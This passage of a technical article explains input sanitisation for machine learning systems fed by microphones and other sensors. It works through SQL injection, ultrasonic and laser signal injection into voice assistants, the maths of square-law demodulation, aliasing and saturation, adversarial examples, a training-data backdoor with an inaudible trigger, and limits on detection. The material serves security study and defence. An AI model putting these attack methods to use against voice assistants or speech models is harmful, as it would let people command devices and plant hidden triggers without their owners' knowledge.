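# Sanitising the inputs of machine learning systems that take signals from microphones and other sensors

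## What it means to sanitise an input, and what a sensor delivers to software

Input sanitisation is the computer security practice of changing or rejecting data from outside a program so that whatever reaches the next stage is safe to process. Programmers developed it for text and files, where the program can inspect everything the other party sent. By contrast, when a machine learning system takes its input from microphones, accelerometers, cameras or other sensors, its software can examine only a series of numbers. Hardware has already turned a physical signal such as sound or light into a voltage, amplified it, filtered it and reduced it to those numbers. Security researchers have exploited this to make voice assistants act on commands that nobody in the room could hear, and to make a motionless phone report that it was moving.

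### Checking text before acting on it

*The Myth of Trust*, a guideline from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes validation from sanitisation. Validation tests an input against rules about its type, range and form, and the program then accepts or rejects the input without changing it. Sanitisation makes the input fit what the receiving component requires, for instance by removing characters, replacing them or escaping them (marking them so that the next program treats them as plain text).

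Suppose a bank's website has a field for a customer's name, and the program pastes whatever the visitor types into a query for its database:

`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = '...'`

A visitor who types `tom' or '1'='1` closes the quotation early, and the rest of the entry becomes part of the query. Since '1' always equals '1', the condition holds for every row, and the database returns every customer's balance. SEI describes the same flaw in a login form, where any row that the query returns counts as a successful login. A validation rule that allows only letters and spaces would block this entry, but it would also block the name O'Brien. Escaping the quotation mark would allow that name, but OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, from a non-profit foundation for software security, calls escaping frail and strongly discourages it. OWASP instead recommends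 prepared statements, with validation as a secondary defence. In a prepared statement, the developer fixes the query in advance and sends the name separately, so the database searches for a customer whose name is literally the whole string.

A sound rule still fails if the program applies it too early. MITRE's public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses lists this error as *CWE-180*, "Validate Before Canonicalize". Canonicalising an input means reducing it to its simplest equivalent form. In MITRE's example, a program accepts only file paths that begin with `/safe_dir/`. It accepts `/safe_dir/../`, but the two dots mean "go up one level", so the simplified path points to `/`, the top of the file system. Another product searched web addresses for "<" and similar characters before decoding hexadecimal sequences, so it let encoded characters such as `%3E` through. Conversion can also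 undo earlier sanitisation. Whenever one database could not convert a character, it also consumed another, which could be the escape mark that had made the query harmless.

The remedy is to decode the input first, only once, and then validate the result. OWASP's *Validate All Inputs* gives the same instruction for UTF-8 text and adds that any input that fails validation should be rejected. MITRE lists the weakness under the broader heading "Early Validation", alongside "Validate Before Filter" (*CWE-181*, 2006), which is closer to the hardware case. In the *CWE-181* example, a script checks a directory name for a forbidden sequence and then removes any tildes. If the forbidden sequence is two dots, the name `.~.` passes the check and the filter turns it into `..`.

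SEI uses a separate term, normalisation, for conversions that lose information, and says these should also be completed before validation. Sensor hardware performs a long conversion of this kind.

### From sound to model

Sound is a fluctuation of air pressure. Its frequency is the number of fluctuations per second, measured in hertz (Hz). People hear from roughly 20 Hz to 20,000 Hz (20 kHz), and sound above that range is called ultrasound. Engineers compare the strength of signals in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale of ratios. A signal of amplitude $A$ is $20\log_{10}(A/A_0)$ dB above one of amplitude $A_0$, so 20 dB is a tenfold difference in amplitude and 60 dB is a thousandfold difference. A filter that weakens a tone by 40 dB therefore leaves a hundredth of its amplitude, so a loud enough tone still gets through.

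The signal chain is the path from a physical stimulus to a model. *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), a study of inaudible voice commands, describes the chain in a typical phone, which begins with the transducer, the part that turns a physical quantity into an electrical signal. Most phones and smart speakers use MEMS microphones, which have tiny mechanical parts etched onto a chip. A thin membrane faces a fixed, perforated plate, and the two form a capacitor. Air pressure bends the membrane and changes the capacitance, and because the charge stays nearly constant, the voltage changes too. The voltage has only one value at each moment, so it combines the effects of everything moving the membrane, from every direction, without recording them separately. Fu writes in *Wicked Bizarre Physics of Sensor Security* that "sensors are a proxy for reality". An accelerometer, for example,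 measures the vibration of a tiny element, which is not necessarily the acceleration of the device.

An amplifier enlarges the transducer's weak voltage, but it cannot deliver more voltage than its power supply provides. Beyond that limit the output flattens, which is called saturation. As Barua and Al Faruque (2022) point out in *Sensor Security*, nobody can recover the exact input from a flattened output. Even within their range, amplifiers and transducers produce output that is not quite proportional to their input. This nonlinearity creates frequencies that were absent from the input, so inaudible sound can leave a copy at audible frequencies in the circuit.

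The signal then passes through a low-pass filter, a circuit that weakens frequencies above a chosen cutoff. In a microphone the cutoff is near 20 kHz, because speech contains nothing above that. The filter reduces noise and prepares the signal for the next stage, but it also removes most of the evidence that ultrasound was present.

The analogue-to-digital converter (ADC) then measures the voltage at regular intervals and stores each measurement as a number. It does not record what happens between measurements, or differences in voltage smaller than its smallest step. The number of measurements per second is the sampling rate, typically 44.1 kHz for audio. A converter can accurately represent only frequencies below half its sampling rate, here about 22 kHz. If the filter lets a higher frequency through, that frequency appears in the stored numbers as a false lower one, an effect called aliasing.

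From here on the steps are digital. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), in *SoK* (the initials stand for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey paper in computer security), trace them for speech recognition. A detector picks out the stretches that contain speech and drops the rest, and a second low-pass filter, this time a program, removes remaining high frequencies. The software cuts the sound into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds and extracts features from each, usually in four operations:

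1. A Fourier transform breaks the frame into its component frequencies.
2. A "mel" filter reweights their intensities in imitation of human hearing, with most weight between 100 Hz and 8 kHz.
3. A logarithm compresses the loudness scale, again as the ear does.
4. A cosine transform rewrites the result as a set of components, of which the software keeps those that hold most of the information and discards the others.

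The mel step works on the intensity of each frequency, so the timing relation between frequencies (their phase) has already been lost by then. The neural network receives a short list of numbers for each frame and assigns a probability to every character. A decoder then searches for the most likely words. In the systems that Zhang and colleagues examined, a phone recognised its wake word locally and sent the processed signal to a remote server, which extracted the features and recognised the command.

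Other sensors follow the same plan with different transducers. Yan, Shin and colleagues, in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on the analogue circuits of sensors, count more than 370 types of sensor and describe all of them with one formula. Each component $i$ receives a legitimate signal $x_i$ and some noise $n_i$, and passes on

$$x_{i+1} = f_i(x_i, n_i),$$

where $f_i$ is the component's input-output function. An attack replaces the noise at one or more stages with a signal of the attacker's choice. No component tests what it receives before it processes it, a property that Yan and colleagues call the "Chain of Blind Trust". The order of parts varies, and some sensors have no filter at all.

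### In-band and out-of-band signals

A sensor's designers intend it to respond to one physical quantity within certain limits. Signals of this kind are called in-band, and for a microphone they are audible sounds. An out-of-band signal is one the sensor was not designed to measure but responds to anyway. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the newest of these surveys, divides out-of-band signals into two types.

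An out-of-range signal is the physical quantity a sensor is meant to measure, but at a frequency or amplitude outside the intended range. The standard example is ultrasound at a microphone. Light strong enough to saturate an optical sensor also counts, even if its colour is one the sensor was built to detect. A cross-field signal is a different physical quantity, such as sound that shakes the moving element of an accelerometer, or radio waves that a wire inside the device picks up as an antenna would.

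A microphone can register light as if it were sound. In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) pointed a 5-milliwatt laser, the strength of a laser pointer, at the opening of a MEMS microphone and varied the beam's intensity in step with an audio signal. When they imposed a sine wave on the laser's current, it appeared at the microphone's output. They call the difference between the physics of microphones and their specifications a "semantic gap", since a data sheet describes a microphone's response to sound and gives an engineer no reason to ask about light. Xiao and colleagues explain the effect as a chain of energy conversions, from light to heat, from heat to movement and from movement to voltage. They sort physical signals into seven kinds (acoustic, optical, mechanical, thermal, magnetic, electromagnetic and electrical) and draw up a seven-by-seven grid of conversions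 between them. Any route through the grid that ends in an electrical signal, and from there in a digital reading, is a possible vulnerability, but only measurement can show whether it carries enough energy to matter.

Researchers differ on which attacks the subject includes. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, 2020) excludes audible sound aimed at a microphone and visible light aimed at a camera, because these attacks manipulate the property the sensor is meant to measure. Barua and Al Faruque include attacks in which the false signal shares the frequency band of the true one, and Yan and colleagues include infrared light aimed at a lidar, a distance sensor that itself uses infrared. All three exclude changes to the measured thing itself, such as holding a flame or a hairdryer to a temperature sensor, because the resulting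 reading is correct for the air around the sensor. These differences matter when comparing defences, since a microphone that rejected all ultrasound and laser light would still pick up a recorded command from an ordinary loudspeaker.

### How a sensor signal differs from text

A pressure wave cannot carry a cryptographic signature to prove who sent it, as the text in the bank's form could have. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen write that the conversion from a physical quantity to an analogue one "fundamentally cannot be authenticated". Cryptography can protect the numbers once they exist, but by then an attack on the physical signal may already have made them false. Manufacturers often put the sensing element, the converter and a small processor into one chip with a digital output. Acoustic attacks on gyroscopes and accelerometers have worked against chips of this kind, so a chip that signed its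 output could put a valid signature on a false reading.

A sensor signal also lacks a grammar. Prepared statements work because a database language has fixed places for commands and data, which lets the developer keep them apart. A recording is a series of numbers, and any series within the converter's range is a possible recording. Software can test whether the spectrum resembles speech, but the result is only a likelihood, and the test will sometimes accept other sounds or reject real speech. Sanitising the input is harder still for voice assistants, because the sound is the command. A forged "open the garage door" matches, word for word, what the owner would say. Sugawara and colleagues observe that many systems carry out a spoken command immediately, without further confirmation.

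Sensor hardware also alters the signal before any program sees it. Software can only check the result of this conversion, so it follows the rule of decoding an input before checking it. But the rule assumes that whatever made the input unacceptable is still visible after decoding. This holds for text. The path `/safe_dir/../` becomes `/`, and a check on `/` catches it. The assumption fails when a microphone circuit turns ultrasound into a voice command. The command is unacceptable because it arrived as ultrasound, and the conversion removes most of the trace of that, leaving the check too little information to work with. Software can also check too early, if it resamples or filters the samples after checking them and before the model receives them.

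### The attacker that most studies assume

Published attacks generally assume that the attacker has no physical access to the target, so she cannot press its buttons, change its settings or install programs on it. Zhang and colleagues also assume that she cannot get the owner to do anything, though she may leave a small loudspeaker near the victim's desk or carry one past. Sugawara and colleagues' attack requires a line of sight to the device, which can be through a closed window. This often also lets the attacker see the indicator lights that come on when an assistant has accepted a command.

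The attacker buys a device of the same model as the target, studies its microphone openings and responses, and then attacks a unit she has never handled. This is a stronger assumption than the cautious one that Xiao and colleagues mention, in which the attacker knows nothing of the target in advance, but it is hard to call unrealistic for a mass-market product. The approach could fail if units of the same model differed too much. Sugawara and colleagues tested for this and found that their attacks worked on other devices of the same model without recalibration.

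Most studies describe two goals for an attacker. In disruption, or denial of service, the attacker makes the readings useless, for instance by playing a sound near the resonant frequency of a drone's gyroscope. In spoofing, the attacker makes the sensor produce plausible but false readings. Disruption usually takes more power and less precision. Xiao and colleagues add a third goal, reading private information from signals that a sensor leaks, but sanitising inputs doesn't address this because the information flows outward.

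Distance deserves more attention than it gets in these models. Sugawara and colleagues argue that because voice assistants often fail to verify who is speaking, their security has come to depend on proximity, with people near the device treated as legitimate and others kept out by walls and locked doors. An attacker who can send a signal through a window bypasses these barriers, and the farther the signal reaches, the more people could attempt the attack. Yan and colleagues leave range out, reasoning that more transmitting power extends it.

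### Signal injection and adversarial examples

Signal injection is the use of a physical signal to make a sensor report something false. An adversarial example attacks a different part of the system. It is an input that someone has optimised to make a model give a wrong or chosen output, while a person notices little or nothing amiss. In the formulation that Abdullah and colleagues give, the attacker takes an input $x$ and looks for a small change $\delta$ that minimises

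$$\ell(f(x+\delta),\, y) + c\,\lVert\delta\rVert .$$

Here $f$ is the model, $y$ is the output the attacker wants, and $\ell$ measures how far the model's output is from $y$. The second term penalises large changes, and the constant $c$ sets how heavily. For speech, the result is a recording that a listener and a recogniser transcribe differently. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) credits Carlini and Wagner with showing in 2018 that a slight change to any recording could make a recogniser transcribe it as any chosen sentence. Listeners could often hear that change, so the 2019 work placed it where louder sounds would mask it.

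The two attacks therefore fail for different reasons. An adversarial example can arrive as ordinary audible sound, so a microphone that reproduces it perfectly helps the attacker. The hard part is fooling the model. Abdullah and colleagues found in 2020 that examples optimised against one speech recogniser almost never worked on another, even when the two shared architecture, training data and initial random seed. Signal injection can deliver plain speech that any recogniser would understand, so the attacker needs to know the hardware but not the model. Xiao and colleagues exclude physical adversarial examples from their survey because these exploit no flaw in the sensor.

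Nothing prevents an attacker from using both, with an optimised signal as the message and an out-of-band route as the means of delivery. *SUAD* (2025) shows the combination at work in a defence. Its method computes one small perturbation meant to spoil the recognition of injected commands in general, shifts it to 18 kHz, and plays it in a loop through the phone's own loudspeaker. Since nobody knows when an attack will begin, the optimisation runs over many possible time offsets. The design target was that the assistant should get more than 70% of perturbed commands wrong. (Inaudibility at 18 kHz depends on the listener: Zhang and colleagues avoided the range from 18 to 20 kHz because children can hear it.)

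In *Can You Hear It?*, Koffas and Conti (2021) altered less than 1% of a speech model's training data so that the model learned to give a chosen answer whenever its input contained an inaudible trigger. They reported success rates of 100%. The trigger also worked when they played it through the air to an Android application.

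## Theory: why a filter placed after distortion comes too late

The low-pass filter in a microphone circuit comes after the membrane and the amplifier. Their nonlinearity can create an audible copy of an ultrasonic command before the signal reaches the filter, which then lets the copy through. A short calculation gives the size of this copy and how much the same filter would reduce it if placed before the distortion.

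### The square-law model

An ideal amplifier multiplies its input by a constant, so a graph of its output against its input is a straight line. The graph of a real component bends slightly. Near its resting point, a smooth curve of this kind has a power series:

$$s_{\text{out}} = A_1 s + A_2 s^2 + A_3 s^3 + \dots$$

Here $s$ is the input at a given moment, $A_1$ is the ordinary amplification, and the other coefficients describe the distortion. In *Inaudible Voice Commands*, Roy, Shen and colleagues keep only the first two terms because the later coefficients are much smaller, which gives the square-law model, $s_{\text{out}} = A_1 s + A_2 s^2$.

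The first term can make a tone louder or quieter but cannot change its frequency. The squared term can. For a single tone of frequency $f$ and amplitude $a$,

$$\left(a\cos 2\pi f t\right)^2 = \frac{a^2}{2} + \frac{a^2}{2}\cos\left(2\pi \cdot 2f\, t\right),$$

so a tone at 40 kHz produces a constant and a tone at 80 kHz. Nobody could hear either of them. Two tones together produce something in between.

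### Two inaudible tones

Suppose tones at $f_1 = 38$ kHz and $f_2 = 40$ kHz, each of amplitude 1, reach the microphone at once. Squaring their sum gives the square of each tone plus twice their product, and the product of two cosines is itself a pair of cosines, one at the sum of the frequencies and one at the difference:

$$2\cos(2\pi f_1 t)\cos(2\pi f_2 t) = \cos\left(2\pi (f_1+f_2) t\right) + \cos\left(2\pi (f_2-f_1) t\right).$$

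The difference is 2 kHz, well inside the range of speech. With illustrative values of $A_1 = 1$ and $A_2 = 0.01$, the output contains these components. The last column shows what remains after an ideal low-pass filter with the 24 kHz cutoff that Roy and colleagues use.

| Frequency | Amplitude | Illustrative value | After the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a constant) | $A_2$ | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 kHz | $A_2$ | 0.01 | 0.01 |
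| 38 and 40 kHz | $A_1$ each | 1 | 0 |
| 76 and 80 kHz | $A_2/2$ each | 0.005 | 0 |
| 78 kHz | $A_2$ | 0.01 | 0 |

The air outside the microphone contains no 2 kHz tone. The two ultrasonic tones drift in and out of step 2,000 times a second, so their combined vibration grows and shrinks at that rate. But every rise above normal pressure has a matching fall below it, so the average stays at zero. The squared term is positive for both, and it is largest when the vibration is strongest. Its average therefore goes up and down 2,000 times a second, which adds a 2 kHz tone to the signal.

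### A voice on a carrier

To send a command instead of a tone, the attacker makes the strength of an ultrasonic carrier follow a recorded voice. If $v(t)$ is the voice, with values between −1 and 1, and $f_c$ is the carrier frequency, the transmitted signal is

$$s(t) = \left(1 + v(t)\right)\cos(2\pi f_c t).$$

Its square is $\tfrac12(1+v)^2$ plus a component centred on twice the carrier frequency. The filter removes that component and also removes the linear term, which is still centred on the carrier. The microphone records

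$$s_{\text{low}}(t) = \frac{A_2}{2}\left(1 + 2v(t) + v^2(t)\right).$$

The constant 1 comes from the carrier multiplied by itself and contains no sound. The term $2v$ comes from the carrier multiplied by the voice and is an exact copy of the command. Yan and colleagues note that radio receivers deliberately use the same effect to shift signals to a lower frequency. The factor $A_2/2$ affects only loudness, so a microphone with a smaller nonlinearity records the same words more quietly.

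The last term, $v^2$, is the voice multiplied by itself, so it contains the sums and differences of all the frequencies in the voice. Roy and colleagues found it weak, and most of it lies underneath the voice, so it hardly affects recognition. If $v$ is a test tone of amplitude $m$, the command term has amplitude $2m$ and the unwanted tone an octave above it has amplitude $m^2/2$, which is $m/4$ times the command's. The unwanted tone is 12 dB below the command at $m = 1$ and 32 dB below it at $m = 0.1$.

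Because $A_2$ is small, the attacker has to transmit loudly or the copy disappears into the noise. The same law applies to the attacker's loudspeaker. Roy and colleagues point out that its diaphragm and amplifier also distort at high power, so bystanders begin to hear the command.

### The order of filter and distortion

If every part of a circuit were linear, a filter would have the same effect before the amplifier as after it, but the squared term makes the order matter. Let $g$ be the fraction of an ultrasonic tone's amplitude that a filter lets through, and suppose the filter leaves 2 kHz untouched.

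With the filter after the distortion, the false tone has amplitude $A_2 = 0.01$, or −40 dB relative to the incoming tones. This holds however small $g$ is, because the filter now receives a genuine 2 kHz signal. To remove it, the filter would also have to remove speech at 2 kHz. With the filter before the distortion, each ultrasonic tone arrives with amplitude $g$, and the false tone comes from their product, so its amplitude is $A_2 g^2$. A filter that removes 60 dB has $g = 0.001$, which gives

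$$0.01 \times 0.001 \times 0.001 = 10^{-8},$$

or −160 dB. The filter has removed 60 dB from each tone and 120 dB from what they produce. For comparison, a 16-bit converter with a range from −1 to 1 has steps of about 0.00003. The tone of 0.01 is more than 300 steps high, while the tone of $10^{-8}$ is some 3,000 times smaller than a single step.

Circuit designers knew this rule from radio interference before anyone applied it to voice commands. Analog Devices' *RFI Rectification Concepts* (2009), a tutorial from a chip manufacturer, shows that a high-frequency signal leaves a constant error in an amplifier, proportional to the square of the signal's amplitude. Halving the interference from 10 to 5 millivolts therefore cuts the error to a quarter, so the tutorial recommends reducing the interference before it reaches the amplifier. Analog Devices' *In-Amp Input RFI Protection* (2008) states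 that once the error exists, "no amount of low-pass filtering" at the amplifier's output will remove it. If the interference is intermittent, the false measurements may go unnoticed.

The advice does not transfer directly to ultrasound. Analog Devices recommends an input filter whose cutoff is at least 100 times the bandwidth of the wanted signal, so that the filter does not weaken it. For audio up to 20 kHz this means a cutoff of 2 MHz. Such a filter weakens radio signals of 100 MHz, but has almost no effect at 40 kHz. Ultrasound lies so close to speech that the filter has to be steep. The simplest type, a resistor and a capacitor, has gain

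$$g = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (f/f_{\text{cut}})^2}}.$$

A first-order low-pass filter placed before the distortion, with a cutoff of 20 kHz, leaves 47% of the 38 kHz tone and 45% of the 40 kHz tone, so the false tone falls only from 0.01 to 0.0021. Removing 60 dB at 40 kHz while still passing speech up to 20 kHz requires a filter about ten times as steep.

Even a steep filter only raises the power that the attacker needs. An attacker who can raise the amplitude of both tones a thousandfold cancels the 60 dB filter completely. At any given power, though, if both tones lose half their amplitude on the way to the microphone, the false tone loses three quarters of its amplitude because of the squaring.

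### Distortion inside the transducer

An electrical filter works on a voltage, and a microphone has no voltage to filter until its membrane has moved. If the transducer itself distorts, the false tone is present in the first voltage that exists in the circuit. Suppose the transducer follows its own square law with coefficients $T_1$ and $T_2$, and a filter sits between it and the amplifier. Leaving out much smaller terms and assuming that the two contributions add, the false tone at the amplifier's output has amplitude

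$$A_1 T_2 + A_2 T_1^2 g^2.$$

The filter acts only on the second part. With $T_1 = 1$, an illustrative $T_2 = 0.001$ and the amplifier values used above, the tone has amplitude 0.011 without a filter and 0.001 with a perfect one. Reducing the rest requires weakening the ultrasound before it reaches the membrane, for example with a cover or a different sound channel. How much of the distortion arises in the membrane and how much in the amplifier has to be measured.

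In a radio attack, by contrast, a filter can be placed before the distortion. Yan and colleagues analyse a 2013 attack in which the wire between a microphone and its amplifier acted as an antenna, and the amplifier's nonlinearity recovered the voice. A filter at the amplifier's input would therefore have preceded the distortion. A cover over the microphone's opening would have made no difference, because the signal never passed through the membrane.

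### Aliasing and saturation

Aliasing needs no nonlinearity in the circuit. A converter that takes 48,000 samples a second measures at the times $t = n/48{,}000$, where $n$ is a whole number. For a 50 kHz tone, sample $n$ is

$$\cos\left(2\pi\,\frac{50{,}000\,n}{48{,}000}\right) = \cos\left(2\pi n + 2\pi\,\frac{2{,}000\,n}{48{,}000}\right) = \cos\left(2\pi\,\frac{2{,}000\,n}{48{,}000}\right).$$

The first part of the angle is a whole number of turns, so it drops out. The remaining samples are exactly those of a 2 kHz tone, and the same calculation gives the same samples for a 46 kHz tone. Yan and colleagues state the general rule that frequencies $f$ and $F_s - f$ have the same samples at sampling rate $F_s$.

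A digital filter that removed everything above 20 kHz would keep this false tone at the full amplitude of the original. A 60 dB filter in front of the converter would reduce it to 0.001 of that amplitude. The same filter reduces the tone produced by the square law by 120 dB, because the square law multiplies two weakened tones together and sampling does not.

Converters have their own low-pass filter, formed by the resistor and capacitor that hold the voltage steady during a measurement. In *A Framework for Evaluating Security in the Presence of Signal Injection Attacks*, Giechaskiel, Zhang and Rasmussen (2019) calculated this filter's cutoff for a range of converters and found that it was often above the sampling rate. One converter that took at most 40,000 samples a second had a cutoff of 2.7 MHz. They also observed distortion and aliasing together in a much slower converter, which took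 19.79 samples a second. When they imposed a 10 Hz message on a high-frequency carrier, the strongest component in the output was at 0.21 Hz. The theory predicts this if distortion doubled 10 Hz to 20 Hz and sampling then shifted it to 20 − 19.79 = 0.21 Hz.

Saturation can also create a signal that a later filter does not remove. Suppose a sine wave of amplitude 1 enters an amplifier with a gain of 1 whose output can fall to −1 but cannot rise above 0.5. The amplifier cuts off only the tops of the wave, so the output averages about −0.11 over a cycle instead of zero. A low-pass filter placed afterwards can remove the wave entirely, but the constant −0.11 remains. In an accelerometer, this constant looks the same as a steady acceleration. If the attacker slowly varies the amplitude of the wave, the offset varies with it, so the attacker can encode a message in the offset.

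Equal limits at 0.5 and −0.5 would create no offset, because the losses above and below would cancel. The power series leads to the same conclusion, because the constant in the output depends only on the even-order terms, $A_2$, $A_4$ and so on, as Giechaskiel and Rasmussen show. Uneven clipping happens easily in practice. Many converters have diodes at their input to protect them from static electricity, and these hold the voltage between zero and the supply voltage. A sensor signal not centred between these limits will reach one first.

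A filter placed before saturation works differently from one placed before square-law distortion. In the example above, halving the wave's amplitude (a 6 dB cut) lowers its peak to the limit of 0.5 and removes the offset altogether.

### When two inputs give the same samples

These cases have a common limit, which does not depend on the particular sensor. Let $F(x)$ be the list of samples that the hardware produces from a physical input $x$, and let $D$ be any program that accepts or refuses a list of samples. If two inputs $x$ and $x'$ give identical samples, then

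$$F(x) = F(x') \quad\Rightarrow\quad D(F(x)) = D(F(x')).$$

If two signals produce the same data, the program gives the same answer for both. For example, if $x$ is a genuine 2 kHz tone and $x'$ is a 50 kHz tone that has aliased to 2 kHz, the program must accept both or refuse both. More computing power, more training data or a larger neural network would not help.

Noise makes exact equality unlikely, but the argument has a version for probabilities. Take any set of recordings and compare how likely the genuine input and the attack are to produce a recording in that set. Let $d$ be the largest difference that any set can give. A program that raises an alarm for some set of recordings has a rate of missed attacks and a rate of false alarms, and

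$$\text{missed attacks} + \text{false alarms} \;\geq\; 1 - d.$$

This follows because the probability of an alarm can be at most $d$ higher for an attack than for a genuine input. At $d = 0$, a detector that catches 90% of attacks also rejects 90% of genuine inputs. At $d = 1$, a perfect detector is possible in principle.

Inaudible voice commands lie between these extremes. If an ordinary loudspeaker played the audible waveform $v + v^2/2$ at the right volume, it would leave practically the same samples as the ultrasonic attack, apart from the constant, and no program could tell the two apart. A voice assistant can reject both, however, because it only needs to accept people, whose speech does not contain the added $v^2/2$ term.

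### What escapes the limit

The term $v^2$ is a trace of the attack that survives the conversion. Roy and colleagues explain why part of it stands out below 20 Hz. Voiced speech consists of a fundamental frequency and its multiples, each occupying a band about 20 Hz wide. Squaring the voice produces components at the differences between its frequencies. Within each band, these differences fall between 0 and 20 Hz, so all the bands add energy to that range. The fundamental frequency of speech lies above 50 Hz, so without an attack this range should contain only noise. During an attack, the energy there rises and falls with the voice, and some detectors look for this pattern.

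Even when distortion leaves a residue, a program may not be able to use it. Roy and colleagues first tried solving the equation for $v$ and checking whether the solution contained the same words as the recording. This failed because any solution is a cleaner version of the recording, so it always contains the same words. A filter that removes the lowest frequencies would also remove the useful part of $v^2$, and Yan and colleagues warn that steep filters can hide the traces of an earlier distortion. An attacker could also play $-v^2$ as ordinary low-frequency sound to cancel the residue, though Roy and colleagues consider an exact match almost impossible, because low-frequency sound and ultrasound reach the microphone in different ways that the attacker cannot measure. They tried and failed to model the residue mathematically, so they offer no proof that every inaudible command must leave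 a detectable residue.

A second sensor changes the function $F$, so two inputs are indistinguishable only if they produce the same output at both sensors. Each added sensor makes some pairs of inputs distinguishable but leaves others indistinguishable. Roy and colleagues say that an additional ultrasound microphone would suffice against ultrasonic commands, because it would pick up the carrier directly. The laser attack demonstrated by Sugawara and colleagues uses no ultrasound, so this microphone would register nothing unusual while the main one recorded a voice.

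Irregular sampling also changes $F$, without adding a sensor. Tones at 2 kHz and 50 kHz give the same measurements only when the measurements are evenly spaced. If one measurement comes 10 microseconds late, the 50 kHz tone has advanced by an extra half cycle and the 2 kHz tone by a fiftieth of a cycle. Yan and colleagues classify irregular sampling as a way to prevent attacks that depend on aliasing, since an attacker who cannot predict the sampling times cannot control the false signal. Irregular sampling does not remove a tone that the circuit created before sampling.

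Active sensors, such as lidars and ultrasonic distance sensors, send out a signal and measure what returns. They can also test for outside signals by pausing at random moments, because anything they receive during a pause cannot be their own echo. Microphones only receive sound, so they cannot use this test.

The remaining way around this limit is to use context. A program that has information that the house is empty can reject a command to open the garage, even if the samples match the owner's voice perfectly. This is consistent with the argument because the program uses information beyond the samples. But because the rule depends on whether the house is empty and not on the signal, it would also reject a real command from the owner if that information were wrong.

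### Giechaskiel, Zhang and Rasmussen's definitions

Two groups have tried to formalise the theory. Giechaskiel and colleagues set out to measure how secure a given device is, using a model with two functions. The first, $H_C$, describes how an attacker's signal gets into the circuit, for example through a wire that acts as an antenna. The second, $H_A$, describes what the converter and its amplifiers and filters do to the signal. The attacker knows both functions and may transmit any signal whose peak voltage is below a fixed limit $V$. Distance and shielding count as losses in $H_C$.

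They then define three kinds of success for the attacker, with names borrowed from the theory of digital signatures:

- An *existential injection* disturbs the readings, without control over the result.
- A *selective injection* makes one chosen waveform appear in the output.
- A *universal injection* is possible when the attacker can produce any waveform within the converter's voltage range and below half its sampling rate.

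The names of the matching security properties run the other way. A system is *universally secure* if even an existential injection fails. The exact condition, for a level $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, is that every permitted attack satisfies

$$\Pr\left[E_s(t) \geq Q + N^{-1}\left(\tfrac{1+\epsilon}{2}\right)\right] \leq \tfrac{1+\epsilon}{2}.$$

$E_s$ is the difference between the stored number and the true sensor voltage, $Q$ is the largest possible rounding error, and ordinary noise stays within the margin $N^{-1}(p)$ with probability $p$. For example, at $\epsilon = 0.8$, noise alone exceeds the margin in 10% of samples, and the system fails the test if an attack can raise that share above 90%.

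Giechaskiel and colleagues prove that, under the definitions, a system with no attacker is universally secure at every level. They also prove that a system secure against a voltage $V$ is secure against any lower voltage, because every signal allowed under the lower limit is allowed under the higher one. Security at one level of $\epsilon$ implies security at every higher level, so each system has a single critical threshold at which it changes from insecure to secure. Engineers can use this threshold to compare two designs.

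To test the method, signals were fed electrically into the headphone jack of a Motorola phone. The critical threshold for disturbance was 0.892, which means that roughly 95% of samples fell outside a margin that noise alone would exceed about 5% of the time. For a chosen waveform, a value near 1 means the injection was accurate. A pure 1 kHz tone scored 0.562. The exponential of that tone scored higher, at 0.747, because its overtones resemble those the circuit added.

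A threshold measured this way reflects only the attacks that someone has tried. The definition of security covers every permitted waveform, and no experiment can test them all, so the method can show that a device is vulnerable but not that it is safe. It also measures how closely the injected signal matches the intended waveform, and a speech recogniser can work with a looser match. Spoken commands worked on the same phone even at carrier frequencies where the injected signal was noisy or distorted. Giechaskiel and colleagues list this result as a universal injection, although it covers only six spoken commands, far fewer than every possible waveform.

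### Yan and colleagues' chain of functions

Yan and colleagues want a common language for all sensors. Combining their component functions $f_i$ gives the sensor's reading, $y = f(x_1, n)$, where $x_1$ is the physical stimulus and $n$ lists the noise at every component. Under attack, only the noise changes:

$$y = f(x_1,\, n + a').$$

The list $a'$ contains what the attacker has managed to inject at each component to bring $y$ close to a chosen value. The injected signal adds to the noise, so a natural disturbance equal to $n + a'$ would give the same reading. This is the identical-samples argument in their notation. They define a detector as a function that outputs 1 for an attack and 0 otherwise. It avoids the limit because it may use the signal between any two components as well as the final reading. One example is a circuit that checks whether an amplifier has saturated, placed before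 the filter, where the evidence still exists.

They then break attacks into steps. An injection step gets the signal into the sensor, and shaping steps such as saturation, distortion, aliasing and filtering turn it into the reading the attacker wants. An ultrasonic voice command is the chain *acoustic injection → distortion → filtering*. The filter after the distortion completes the demodulation by removing the carrier and leaving only the command.

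Yan and colleagues use these chains to predict attacks, not to prove theorems. They replace a step in a known chain with another that has the same effect. Replacing radio with ultrasound in the 2013 attack, for example, gives the inaudible voice commands that Zhang and colleagues published in 2017. They made that prediction in hindsight, but they also predicted, without hindsight, that sound could control a magnetometer's readings through aliasing and an accelerometer's through distortion. A chain shows that an attack is conceivable, but one cannot calculate the power required without values for the functions in the chain.

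The model also supports defending a system by blocking steps in the attack chain, because an attack needs every step. Blocking one step stops the attack, and blocking every known step would force attackers to find a chain made up entirely of new ones. This defence fails if a step is only weakened, as it is by the 60 dB filter in the earlier calculation, because a stronger transmitter restores the attack.

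Xiao and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the field still lacked a unified framework. Their proposal adds a level above the component and sensor levels, for systems that combine several sensors or act on their readings.

### Where the square law fails

Roy and colleagues report that microphone components are close to linear below 20 kHz and become nonlinear above about 25 kHz. The square law is memoryless, meaning that its output at each instant depends only on the input at that instant, so with a fixed $A_2$ it would distort speech in the same way as ultrasound. $A_2$ therefore cannot be a constant. It is better understood as the value near one carrier frequency, which is enough to derive the voice command but not to predict what happens at another carrier.

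Giechaskiel and colleagues use a more general formula from research on amplifiers. For a tone of frequency $f_m$ on a carrier of frequency $f_c$, the recorded voltage is

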